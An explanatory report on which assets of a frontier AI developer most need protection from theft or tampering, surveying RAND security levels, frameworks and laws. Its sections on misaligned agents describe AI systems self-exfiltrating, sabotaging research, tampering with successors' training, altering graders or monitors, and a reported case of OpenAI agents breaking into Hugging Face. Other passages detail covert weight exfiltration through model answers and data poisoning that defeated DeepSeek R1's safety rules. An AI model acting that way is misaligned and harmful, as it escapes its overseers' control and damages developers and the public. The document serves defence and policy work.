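# Which assets of an AI developer most need protection from theft or tampering

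## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company whose models are among the most capable in existence. Its security staff face the same problems as staff at any technology firm, such as leaked passwords, out-of-date software and disgruntled employees, but they also guard assets that few other companies own. The best known is the file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Most published work on AI security starts with the weights, but a developer also has research ideas, datasets, secret tests, safety filters and a great deal of internal software to protect. Specialists disagree about which asset most needs protection.

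### From raw data to a working product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the building of an AI system into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers begin by collecting training data, much of it from the public internet, and removing duplicates and harmful material. Anyone could collect some of this data again, but other parts, such as examples labeled by paid workers or generated with the developer's own software, may exist nowhere else.

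In pretraining, the next stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. RAND, an American research institute, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of that year's leading models filled terabytes of storage. The report also supplied much of the field's vocabulary.

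Data and chips are of little use to someone who does not know what to do with them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern pretraining, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data at scale. Others concern the later stages of training, or ways to run a finished model faster and more cheaply. An insight may be a trick that one researcher could explain to another in a few sentences, or a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. The same insight can be in the code, a slide deck and somebody's memory. The definition excludes weights and raw datasets, although a person who has the weights can work out some of the insights behind them.

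Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training makes it useful. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward sometimes comes from human preferences, but in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, it often comes from a program. An RL environment packages such tasks with the tools the model may use and a grader, the program or model that scores each attempt. The model learns whatever the grader rewards, including things the developer did not mean to reward.

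Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. They need held-out evaluations, which are tests kept secret and out of the training data. If the questions get into the training data, a problem called contamination, the model may have learned the answers, and its score no longer measures ability. Some evaluations measure how useful a model is and others test for dangerous abilities, so a false score can mislead the company about either.

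Before release, the developer connects the model to a chat interface, web access and usually a safety classifier, which is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Customers reach the system over the internet, and the company's own staff use it too. Once the model is deployed, attackers can collect its answers. By training another model on them, a process called distillation, a rival can copy some of the model's abilities without access to its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts outputs among a developer's critical assets. It also lists the most capable models, the research and software behind them, and the inputs.

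Internal tooling supports all these stages. It consists of the code, credentials, build systems, monitors and AI agents the company uses to train and run its models. It matters partly because an attacker who compromises it can use it to reach the company's other assets.

### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Security engineers distinguish attacks by what the owner loses. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which the US standards agency NIST wrote for federal bodies, defines three kinds of loss. A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, a loss of integrity is its unauthorised modification or destruction, and a loss of availability is the disruption of access to it.

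*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives examples of how an AI developer's secrecy, integrity and availability can be breached. A thief breaches the secrecy of the weights by copying them. An attacker breaches the model's integrity by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. An attacker breaches availability by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding. Banerjee and Aarne think the market already deals with outages fairly well, because an outage immediately costs the company revenue and annoys its customers. The argument over priorities is mostly about theft and tampering.

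NIST had agencies rate each kind of information as low, moderate or high, separately for the three losses. A single rating would hide which loss does the most harm, as NIST's examples show. At a power plant that supplies a large military installation, an outsider would do no harm by reading the sensor data, but the harm from altering it would be high. The files of a criminal investigation are rated high for secrecy and moderate for integrity.

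Text that an AI developer takes from public web pages is hardly secret, but someone who can add a few pages to the collection may be able to change the model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek used those repositories to train its R1 model, and the planted text later let users get around the model's safety rules. Pliny stole nothing and didn't need access to DeepSeek's systems. By contrast, a leak alone can ruin a held-out evaluation, because the test becomes worthless once its questions reach a training set, even if nobody has altered them.

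NIST also had a rule that passwords and encryption keys need as much protection as the most sensitive information on the system. By that logic, a login that can overwrite a model's weights should have the same integrity rating as the weights.

### Five grades of attacker

How much protection an AI developer needs depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five categories of operational capacity. Each category covers operations up to roughly the strength shown here.

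| Operational capacity | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
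| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; insiders have access and fewer resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
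| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The figures describe a single operation, not an attacker's total wealth. A leading state can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so a developer worried about such a state still has to consider how badly the state wants the particular asset. The grades are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those below it. OC3 is unusual because it includes both an outside gang and a single employee. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

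In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to give more and more power to attackers with few resources. RAND's definitions can still apply because they grade an operation by what it is comparable to. One person whose AI tools do the work of ten professionals therefore belongs in OC3, regardless of how much money they have.

Five security levels match the five capacities. A system at SL1 can likely thwart an OC1 attack, and so on up the scale, but RAND is more cautious at the top, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force includes security engineers from the leading developers, want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They are starting with the parts that take years, such as buildings and hardware.

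A company can protect different assets at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote a separate set of levels for algorithmic insights, and give the example of a developer that keeps its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Someone has to choose a level for every asset, so the ranking of assets matters in practice.

### An attacker already inside

RAND's five grades do not include the developer's own AI agents. These systems write code, run experiments and hold credentials, so they could steal or tamper with assets without a budget or a break-in. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against hostile states to cover much of this danger, and the first draft of their standard has no measures specifically for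 it.

The US government's definition of an insider threat does not require a motive, because it covers an insider who does harm with authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the definition to AI models on that basis. A security team can therefore plan for a harmful AI agent without first settling whether the agent intends anything.

Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents among four main attackers, along with states, human insiders and terrorist organisations. They worry that a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. A developer that uses its models to automate AI research would give such a model many opportunities to do this. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's Code of Practice requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to guard against self-exfiltration,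 in which a model copies itself outside the provider's control.

An AI agent may also target different assets than a human spy would. A rival company can use a stolen trade secret, but an agent that pursues reward or tries to avoid correction might gain more by altering a grader or a monitor.

### Five questions to ask of each asset

NIST's ratings measure only how bad a loss would be. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (Radack, 2004), a NIST bulletin on the rules, says protection should also reflect the threats, the system's weaknesses and how well the available controls work. For an AI developer, this means asking five questions about each asset: how much harm its compromise would do, how much the particular attacker could do with it, how exposed it is, whether anyone would notice the compromise and the developer could undo it, and what protection would cost.

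Harm is the hardest to assess because it depends on whose harm counts, so two people can agree on every fact about an asset and still rank it differently. A company cares about its revenue and its position, a government about the country's technological lead, and the public about its safety. If a technique leaks that makes every kind of model cheaper to train, the company loses an advantage, and so does its country if the leak reaches a foreign rival. Whether society is worse off is "a complex and highly contested question", according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A technique that helped novices build biological weapons might have almost no commercial value and still be far more dangerous to lose.

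What an attacker can do with an asset varies just as much. A stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief who lacks chips, data and engineers, unless the thief sells it to someone who has them. Likewise, someone who tampers with training data by poisoning public web pages cannot be sure that the developer will collect those pages, or that the pages will change the model as intended.

An asset's exposure depends on its size, how many people need it for their work, where copies are stored, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, but a good idea can slip out in conversation at a party. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even a low-skilled (OC1) attacker could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems or a talkative former employee.

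Theft and tampering differ most in how they can be detected and repaired. A developer can't recall a stolen copy but can keep using the original. After tampering, the developer can't be sure the original is sound. Some tampering is easy to catch. Random changes to a model's weights cause a sudden jump in its error rate, which engineers can see by comparing the model with saved versions. Banerjee and Aarne warn that poisoned training data is much harder to find, because its effect becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace.

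Cost can change the order of priorities that the other questions suggest. The lowest two security levels for insights are good ordinary practice. Level 5 can mean isolated and shielded buildings, a ban on remote work, limits on travel and even living quarters on site. The experts in the RAND study largely agreed that such measures give strong protection and are very expensive, but they disagreed about whether they are worth it. Cost also changed the order when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked industry and government leaders to rank areas of security work separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by foreign states ranked first for importance. A shared library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance.

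## The case for putting model weights first

The argument for protecting model weights first goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report led by Sella Nevo. The report calls the weights "the crown jewels of an AI organization's work". It argues for concentrating on them because a thief gains more from the weights than from any other single asset, and because a company can guard them more easily than its ideas or data.

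### What a thief gets

Training a frontier model takes computing power, data and research, and the weights hold the result. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Unlike a thief who has only a training recipe, one who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of layers the weights fit into, and hardware to run it on. A skilled thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights file. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

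The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A customer who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon has to get past its safety classifiers, and the company can close the account. A thief with a private copy faces neither obstacle and can retrain the model to stop refusing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the thief would also be free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies to deploy models safely. Attackers can already look for flaws in closed models by studying similar open-weight ones, which anyone may download. A stolen copy of the model a company is selling would presumably be even more useful for finding them.

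RAND's study covers only the theft of model weights. Its researchers wrote that the secrecy of code and data matters too, as does the integrity of the model (someone might alter the weights instead of copying them), but they left those subjects to others. They did not score weights against the other assets, so the study explains why a company might start with weights but doesn't establish a full order of priority.

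### From attack vectors to security levels

The researchers began by listing ways to steal weights and arrived at 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks
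- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The team listed an attack vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. The vectors range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

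Experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each of RAND's five grades of attacker. The score reflects how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average tech company with basic security. Eight vectors scored 1 for everyone up to criminal gangs (OC3) but higher for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. The scores roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions. Experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but differed widely about spies, break-ins, suppliers and what the strongest states can do.

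RAND used these scores to build a benchmark for each security level. It assigned each defence against an attack vector to the lowest level whose matching attackers could plausibly use that vector, then adjusted the benchmarks after further rounds of expert comment. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it. The table shows some of the measures that concern the weights directly.

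| Level | Where the weights are and who can reach them | Limits on what leaves | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in ordinary cloud data centres, encrypted; the company logs access | None | No set number |
| SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops; staff log in with hardware keys | None, but the company tracks copies | No set number |
| SL3 | In a few central places; staff use restricted interfaces | For staff who run their own code, for example, under 1% of the file's size a year | Two |
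| SL4 | On physically separate machines | A hardware cap on all connections together, for example 5% of the file's size a year | Four |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, or inside tamper-proof hardware that cannot output the weights | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network | Eight |

A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. Defending against strong states takes more layers because they are likely to have several unknown software flaws to use at once. Extra effort in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, since a thief who finds an unguarded backup doesn't need to defeat the encryption on the main copy.

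Experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

Others have since built on this scheme, including Thiergart and colleagues in their draft SL5 standard. Some developers now publicly commit to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, though others have promised nothing. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while a program is using it. Two years later, the leaders surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance among areas of AI security work, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Sella Nevo was a senior author of both studies, so their findings are not entirely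 independent.

### Why a large file is easier to guard than an idea

Many employees use a model, but very few need to read its weights. A company can therefore keep a handful of copies on dedicated servers and give its staff an interface that runs the model without exposing the weights. For SL3, RAND suggested that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. The architecture is much harder to contain, because researchers and engineers throughout the company need to know it, and much of the training data was never under the company's sole control.

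The size of the file also helps the defender, because a limit on outgoing data slows the theft of a large file. RAND gives the example of a server on which researchers may run any code they like but which sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Over an uncapped connection of one gigabit per second, it would take a little over two hours. The cap does almost nothing to protect ideas, because a page of text describing a new training technique would get through in about half a minute.

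A thief may not need to copy the full file, because models still work fairly well when each weight takes up only four bits, and part of a model may be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advised companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. In the example, that cuts the transfer to about 28 years, which is still far too long to help a thief.

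More generous limits leave much less margin. RAND also suggested giving perhaps 50 approved researchers a gigabyte of output a month each. An attacker who took over all 50 accounts could remove the full terabyte in 20 months, or the discounted version in two. The experts argued heatedly about output limits in general, with some considering them extremely useful and nearly painless and others expecting them to hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves. RAND conceded that limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

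### Theft through the model's answers

A company can't limit a public chatbot's output to 400 kilobytes an hour, because customers are paying for that output. An attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers and collect them through customer accounts. If the service sends out about a terabyte a day and the attacker can use all of it, they could steal a one-terabyte model in a day.

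*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers for hidden data. A language model picks each word partly at random, and the computer derives that randomness from a starting number called a seed. If the company records the seed, a separate trusted server can rerun a random sample of requests and check whether the model would have given those answers. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change a word even when no one has tampered with the server, so the check has to allow a narrow range of mismatches, and an attacker can hide data only within that range.

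The researchers tried the method on four open-weight models. On the largest, which has 30 billion weights, it reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. At that rate, the one-day theft would take more than 200 days. The result holds only if the attacker has no other way to get data out of the building and doesn't control the logs or the checking server. A real intruder who had reached the model server might well have found other routes.

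*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who shrinks the weights before smuggling them out through the model's answers. It tests three defences that alter the weights, using small open models with 1.5 billion weights.

One defence was to train the model a little further, with a penalty for patterns that make its weights easy to compress. This made the weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A second defence was to keep rearranging the weights, without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen on different days would not fit together. This proved weak because an attacker can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically, although rebuilding a whole model was considerably harder than rebuilding one layer.

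The most promising defence was a forensic watermark. The defender makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights that together encode a 128-bit message recording when and where the copy was made. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one data-centre chip. Brown and colleagues then trained the marked model on 1.2 million tokens of new text and could still read the message without error. They marked only one layer and did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark. A watermark cannot prevent theft, but it can show a company that a model found elsewhere is its own and which server it came from.

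To prevent theft, the researchers favoured strict upload limits, which they considered among the simplest and most effective measures. They also suggested keeping the language model physically separate from the servers that send out images and voice, which need far more bandwidth than text.

Slowing a theft is useful only if someone is likely to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. They set *p* at 0.1% but stress that it depends heavily on the situation. At that rate, a 200-day theft succeeds about 82% of the time. If better monitoring raised the daily chance of detection to 1%, it would succeed about 13% of the time. A company that uses only output limits or only monitoring therefore loses much of the benefit.

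### The record so far

As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Intruders had breached AI companies in other ways, for instance through Microsoft's email systems. In two well-known leaks, Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024, but both companies had already shared the files with outsiders.

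A breach in October 2026 came closer. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, disclosed that criminals had reached its development machines through a cloud supplier. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that the criminals gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data", which may or may not include weights. Greig also describes gangs that hijack companies' paid access to AI models and run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, so criminals who only want to use a good model have little reason to steal the weights.

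Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six firms based in China of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An upload cap set to match customer demand does little to stop this, because it has to let through the answers that customers pay for. But distilled models usually perform well below the originals, as Brown and colleagues note, so the weights are still worth more to a rival.

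The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would have good reason to use it in secret. The record does suggest that theft of weights is not yet a routine crime, unlike theft of passwords and customer data.

### What a stolen model is worth

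The best argument for putting weights first is that nobody can undo their theft. A company can replace a stolen password within minutes, but it cannot send safety updates to a thief's copy of a model. If the thief publishes the weights, websites can take them down, which will stop casual users, but determined people will keep their own copies.

The thief does need hardware. Just loading a terabyte of weights takes 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. That rules out most amateurs, but a state or a wealthy gang could buy or rent the chips. A state that wanted to offer the model to millions of people would need far more, and its chip supply might then limit it more than its lack of weights.

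A stolen model also loses value as newer ones appear, at a rate that depends on how fast the field is moving. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who takes months or years to extract a model may end up with one that is no longer worth having. A defender can therefore succeed just by slowing the thief down.

Open-weight models are the most serious problem for this case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best of them less than a year behind the best closed models. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States. If a free model will soon match the stolen one, the thief gains only the months in between, and the developer may have spent heavily to protect a short lead. RAND accepted the underlying point, writing that securing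 particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

Those months could still matter a great deal. If a new model is the first that can give real help with a biological weapon, its theft takes away time that governments would otherwise have to prepare. An open model with the same general ability may also be less dangerous, because its developer can remove hazardous material from the training data before release. A developer that never meant to release its weights may have relied instead on separate classifiers, which a thief doesn't have to run. The case for protecting weights first is therefore strongest for a company's newest and most dangerous models, and weak for older ones that free alternatives already match.

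## What published frameworks and laws protect

Model weights also come first in most company and government documents on how AI developers should protect themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a company's policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its own models. Eleven other companies have followed, and the European Union and California have passed laws that refer to these frameworks. Each document names some assets and leaves out others, though none sets out to rank them. All of them cover theft, but only some also cover tampering.

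### Company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties protection to what a model can do. At the first threshold, where a model significantly helps people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against misuse by customers and theft of the weights by individuals or small teams. At the next, where a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, the recommendation extends to "stolen or modified model weights", and Anthropic thinks meeting it would probably require security close to RAND's level 4.

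The widest protections apply once models can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic then recommends controls on every insider, including the chief executive. These have to cover internal tools, which are less restricted than the public product, and unauthorised changes to models. Another threshold applies when AI systems could sabotage the company from within, for example by manipulating the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. Developers should then limit what those systems can access, review their code and monitor them.

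These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, fund ambitious security research and log all critical AI development. AI systems would search the logs for security threats, suspicious insiders (human or AI), and training processes or data that conflict with the public document describing how Anthropic's models should behave. In its separate safety roadmap, Anthropic's security goal is to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models.

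An older and more practical list from Anthropic covers more assets. In October 2024, the company described, without committing to them, the controls it planned for its next security standard. These included restricting access to training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before training), requiring a record of where each software package came from, and planting fake model weights to catch intruders. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, who are among the people best placed to steal or alter these assets.

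In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI assessed the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

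The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe, including the duty to "ensure adequate cybersecurity protection for models". That duty could cover both theft and tampering, but the wording does not specify what counts as adequate. When OpenAI (2026) announced this framework, it said the earlier one remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

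OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, while still reviewing an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company set requirements for developing models as well as releasing them, and the requirements get stricter as the risk rises. In eWeek's view, the bigger test will be whether OpenAI's next Preparedness Framework makes these emergency measures permanent.

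Nevo was unimpressed by what OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised by 2025. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, a level that would not stop a criminal syndicate or an insider. OpenAI, by his reading, had committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

### Laws built on company promises

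The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A provider can show that it complies by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack. The Code also covers the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control.

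California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. The law has no matching requirement for training data, research ideas or secret tests.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write cautiously. Promising to keep training data free of tampering creates a duty they might fail to meet, so they risk very little by promising "appropriate" measures instead.

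### The Task Force's draft standard

The Security Level 5 Task Force has tried to cover more. It began in March 2025 and aims to let companies put SL5 protection in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its first draft standard mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research. Such a company's best model may be worth more for its in-house research than for its income from customers, and a foreign state would have strong reasons to steal it or hold it back.

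The draft calls for secrecy, integrity and availability for all of a developer's critical assets, but its most specific rules concern model weights. The developer would train models and do research on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights of the most sensitive models would stay in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, which should hinder both tampering and theft. A physical limit on outgoing data would hold even if other defences failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. AI agents could still write and run experiments, but only on confined machines outside the enclaves.

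The draft bases its rules for outside data on how companies deal with computer viruses. Everything a model might take in, including training sets, evaluation data and code, would stay in a separate staging area until automated systems had screened it. People would review what the systems flagged, or at least a sample of it. The company would also record which version of the detector had screened each batch, so that it could recheck old data when detectors improved. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's best detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so the draft also requires companies to invest in better ones.

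The Task Force built these rules on *SP 800-53*, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which organisations with high security needs already use. NIST leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control requires the organisation to block "unsanctioned information" at the border between two systems, and the organisation decides what that means. The Task Force fills in that blank with poisoned data, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules). A developer that filled in the blanks without considering AI could follow the catalogue closely and still never check its training data for poison.

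Staff would fall into five sensitivity levels based on their access to the protected models and to critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for ordinary company access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. Everyone would complete a background form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at SenL-3 would have to report foreign contacts, and those at SenL-5 would face restrictions even after leaving the company. Only SenL-5 staff could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The Task Force doubts that private background checks are enough against a hostile state, and asks whether companies will need the government's help.

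The draft also gives assets sensitivity labels. Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, described in a January 2026 post on Hacker News (as luiscosio) how a company would label its weights, training data, evaluation sets, agent tools and deployment settings according to how dangerous they are. The label would determine who could use the asset, where it could run, what the company logged and whether two people had to approve an action. This is closer to a ranking than anything in the company frameworks, although the order would depend on how each company applied the labels.

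Another commenter objected that guarding the files could not succeed because attackers can always study a model through its answers. Cosio replied that the Task Force was experimenting with very narrow channels between a model and its users. He did not think these channels were practical for current models, but he hoped to learn how a company might run a far more dangerous model.

The rules for buildings show the priorities more clearly. Thiergart and colleagues start from the standards that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. A company that mainly fears theft of weights and encryption keys needs fewer of those standards than one that also fears sabotage, rogue AI systems and theft of algorithmic ideas.

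### A national sprint

Nevo proposed in 2025 that the US government lead a two- to three-year push towards SL5. He had led RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, but his proposal covers "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". It would harden every interface to the weights, including those that insiders use, so that no one could extract them or change them single-handedly. It also lists algorithmic insights as sensitive assets that need access controls.

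Under the programme, government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Agencies would map the supply chain of AI hardware and software to find where someone could tamper with a component. The government would first build small secure sites to run finished models, and then a full data centre costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo wanted the tools to exist before anyone urgently needed them, but he did not argue that every company should work at SL5 immediately.

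His argument for government money depends partly on the risk of tampering. A backdoor that a foreign state plants in a model for use in a future war doesn't hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

The table compares the documents by the assets they name and the kinds of attack they address.

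| Document | Assets named | Theft or tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, advice to industry (2026) | Model weights; internal tools; successors' training and safety evidence | Both: "stolen or modified model weights" |
| Anthropic, own plans (2026) | Models; training processes and data, through logging | Both |
| OpenAI, legal framework (2026) | Models | Not specified: "adequate cybersecurity protection" |
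| Google DeepMind's framework, as Nevo described it in 2025 | Models with dangerous abilities | Theft, since SL2 is a grade of protection for weights |
| EU code of practice | Models | General cybersecurity, including self-exfiltration |
| California's SB 53 | Unreleased model weights | Both |
| SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues (2026) | Most capable models; research and software; inputs; outputs | Both, and loss of availability |
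| National sprint, by Nevo (2025) | AI systems, including weights and algorithmic insights | Both: "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage" |

Every row includes models or their weights. The Task Force's list is the broadest, but it does not mention RL environments or safety classifiers, which would be covered only if they counted as software or inputs.

### What security leaders would do first

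*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, gives separate scores for importance and cost-effectiveness, which might seem to offer the ranking that these documents lack. Gekker and colleagues arrived at the scores by holding structured interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, then refining the results at a workshop of experts.

A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance, followed by sharing information about attacks, rules for what AI agents may do, confidential computing, and techniques for getting AI to write more secure code. The shared resource library ranked first for cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for expert test attacks, plans for responding to incidents, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, and the study of how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on. Information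 sharing did well on both lists, ranking second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

These rankings of measures can't easily be turned into a ranking of assets. Confidential computing can protect weights, code and data, so its fourth place is little evidence of which of the three matters most. The hardware module for weights, in eighth place, is the only entry in the importance list devoted to a single asset. That may mean the leaders cared particularly about weights, or only that weights are the one asset with a proposed dedicated device.

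The rankings also come from a small group, and some of the researchers had a financial interest in them. Several work for Irregular, which sells test attacks and security assessments to AI developers, and they helped design the interviews and the workshop. The specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness could increase demand for Irregular's services. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for signs of bias.

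### How far practice falls short

Developers publish little about how secure they actually are. The most direct estimate comes from *Security*, a talk that Thiergart (2025) gave in May of that year as co-leader of the Task Force. Drawing on her own contacts rather than an audit, she guessed that most frontier companies were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. Researchers at some companies still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND's benchmark rules out from SL2 upwards.

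The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the SL5 project, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5, the highest level, and will probably still do so when AI begins to automate AI research. In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe a gap in chip security that no developer can close alone. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for some of their security, and makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect against physical attack. Better protections have to go into a chip's design years before anyone can buy it.

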